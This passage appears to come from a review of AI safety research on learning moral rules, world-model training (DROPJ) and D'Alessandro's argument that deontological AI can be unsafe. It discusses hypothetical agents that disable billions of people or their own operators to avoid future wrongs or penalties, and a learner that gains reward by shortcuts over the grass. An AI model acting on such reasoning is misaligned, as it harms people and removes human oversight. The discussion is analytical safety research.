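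Dargasz built a prototype and reports promising first tests, in which it learned rules from feedback and followed them. She also found limitations in the architecture, and leaves to future work the handling of different classes of individuals, which Holtman's choice between humans, pigeons and cats requires. Another difficulty is accounting for the number of people affected. A rule that puts rescue first would let the robot push one person into the river to save another, which Dargasz considers arguably sound. The same rule would let it push three people in to save one, unless the judge had added a reason that refers to the number of people on the bridge.

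Giving an agent reasons may reduce the number of mistakes it needs to make in order to learn, but, as with Holtman's button, the agent is first corrected only after somebody has drowned.

### Making the mistakes in a learned simulator

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method in which the mistakes happen in a simulator instead of the real environment. The simulator is a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of earlier behaviour to simulate the environment. A person controls the agent inside it and deliberately visits both dangerous and safe situations. The person then views pairs of short clips from these sessions and judges whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also chooses which one they prefer. A reward model is trained on these answers, and the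 agent plans its actions by trying out sequences in the simulator.

The reward model predicts the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The reason for a preference determines the target for P(A). If the person prefers A because B is unsafe, the target is 1. If both clips are safe and A is simply better driving, the target is 0.75. For one pair taken alone, a target of 0.75 makes the reward of A exceed that of B by ln 3, about 1.1, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the two apart. This is how a "justification" makes safety count for more than speed.

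In a car-racing game, where driving on the grass counted as unsafe, the person spent about five minutes driving in the simulator and 66 minutes answering 500 questions. Preferences with justifications led to significantly less driving on the grass than preferences alone, but made the car slower on bends. A second person's answers to the same questions produced an agent that scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass. Among the questions both people had answered, they disagreed on only 2% of those involving an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of those in which both clips were safe.

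A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person could name the most serious danger in a pair of clips. Each danger had its own target. Lowering the target for potholes from 1 to 0.95 made the car stay on the road but hit more potholes, while lowering the target for grass had the opposite effect. A designer could therefore change priorities by tuning constants, which Holtman had doubted, but only because a person had already identified the dangers. The constants also interacted: giving less weight to collisions made the car hit more potholes too, since a collision often pushed it into one.

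### What this says about learning without a model

Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained DRQV2, a model-free algorithm that learns from images, directly in the game. DRQV2 reached an average score of about 2,800, a third higher than that of the second person's DROPJ agent, but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The DROPJ agent spent none because it trained entirely in the simulator.

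The large difference in damage during learning supports Holtman's preference for agents that predict before they act. But the two agents also had different goals. DRQV2 learned from the game's own reward, which gives 10 points for each new stretch of track and takes away 1 for each step off the road. A shortcut over the grass therefore raises the score if it gains one stretch of track for fewer than ten steps off the road. DROPJ learned from answers that put safety first. Isolating the effect of the world model would require giving both agents the same reward, which none of the researchers' comparisons did.

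The figure of zero also excludes the unsafe driving used to train the simulator. The world model for the basic game learned from 600 recorded drives, in which the researchers played mostly safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose. Somebody therefore had to drive on the grass before the agent could learn to avoid it. With recordings of street traffic, those examples would have to come from past or staged accidents. The car still drove nearly as well when the model learned from only 25 drives, but with ten it could barely drive. The method also needed correct answers about danger, and failed once more than about 15% of them were wrong.

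For the question raised in 2020, the main advantage of the world model was that it let a person judge dangerous behaviour before the agent had tried any of it. The moral information still came from the person. A model-free agent could in principle learn from the same reward model, but it would have to practise either in the simulator, and so rely on a world model, or in the real world.

### Moral behaviour and safe behaviour

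All these methods assume that an agent with better moral judgement will be less dangerous, but D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this isn't necessarily true. He calls an AI system morally aligned if it can evaluate almost any action by plausibly moral rules and those rules largely guide its actions. A safe system doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on extreme harms such as human extinction.

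An AI system can be safe without being moral, and vice versa. An abusive and dishonest chatbot is immoral but safe if it is confined to a laboratory where only a few unbothered researchers talk to it. A system that follows a recognised moral theory by aiming for the best overall consequences could be very unsafe, because it might sacrifice many human test subjects. Deontology bases morality on duties and permissions more than on outcomes. D'Alessandro argues that its usual strong duties not to harm can themselves be dangerous, although they make it look like a safer choice.

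Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm counts ten times as much as benefit, and that a typical life contains 30 units of good and 5 of bad. Creating that life then scores 30 − 50 = −20, so having a child is wrong even though the child would be glad to be alive. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument that applies to nearly all actions. Even a short drive can slightly change when other people conceive children, and so change who is born and what harms they suffer and cause. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro thinks there is a good reply to this argument, but a machine with the standard principles might not accept it.

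An AI system that only refused to act would be useless but harmless. The danger arises if it also tries to prevent itself from doing wrong later. It may expect people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, and conclude that it should disable about 10¹⁰ people now to avoid helping them. If its rules forbid force, it might instead persuade people to stop having children.

Adding a strict safety rule on top of the moral ones doesn't easily solve this. Almost every action has a tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against any such chance would forbid almost everything. A rule that allows risks below a fixed threshold gives no guidance when every available action carries a risk above it, as when the agent must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction.

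D'Alessandro concludes that safety should take priority when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. One of his reasons is that people can never be certain a system has the right morality, and they can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. He doesn't claim that moral alignment is pointless, or that every moral theory leads to disaster.

D'Alessandro's argument applies most clearly to systems that follow an explicit theory to its conclusion. The rankings in *MoralityGym* count harms and give no credit for benefits, so an agent could satisfy them by making sure there was nobody to harm. This problem doesn't appear in the grid because each scenario has a fixed number of people. The argument is weaker against systems that learn from people's judgements of particular cases, since nearly everyone would reject a plan to end humanity. His definition of moral alignment includes such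 systems, but his detailed examples are about theories.

### The argument applied to option-preserving agents

A penalty on lost options has much the same structure as the principles that worry D'Alessandro. Relative reachability counts losses but gives no credit for gains, and an inaction baseline treats causing a loss as worse than allowing it. Setting the scale factor too high is known to produce an agent that does nothing, which is the harmless form of the problem he describes.

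The baseline determines whether the dangerous form follows. A birth is irreversible because the agent can no longer bring about a world in which that child was never born. An agent whose baseline is the starting state would therefore have some reason to prevent births, just as it had a reason to take the diner's sushi, and it would arrive at a policy against having children without any moral theory. If the baseline is inaction, people also have children in the comparison world, so preventing births would usually leave the agent with fewer options.

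An agent's motive to avoid its own future wrongs resembles that of Armstrong's robot, which gave up the ability to move south so that its later penalties would be smaller. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent can always decline a harmful order without penalty, so it gains nothing by disabling the people who give the orders unless they can force it to comply. If the agent expects 3 in penalties from forced work and only 1 from disabling its operators, disabling them reduces its total penalty by 2. As with the off-switch, counting gains as well as losses could increase the penalty for disabling them.

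The opposite combination, safe but immoral, is easy to find among these agents. A delivery robot that leaves someone to drown may be no threat to humanity. Turner's decision to limit power before preventing ordinary damage follows the order of priority that D'Alessandro recommends, and both put most weight on harms that people could never correct. But D'Alessandro gives safety priority only where the risk of catastrophe is great enough. A vehicle that must choose between one human and two pigeons poses no such risk, so his argument gives its designer no reason to leave out the information that a human life matters more.
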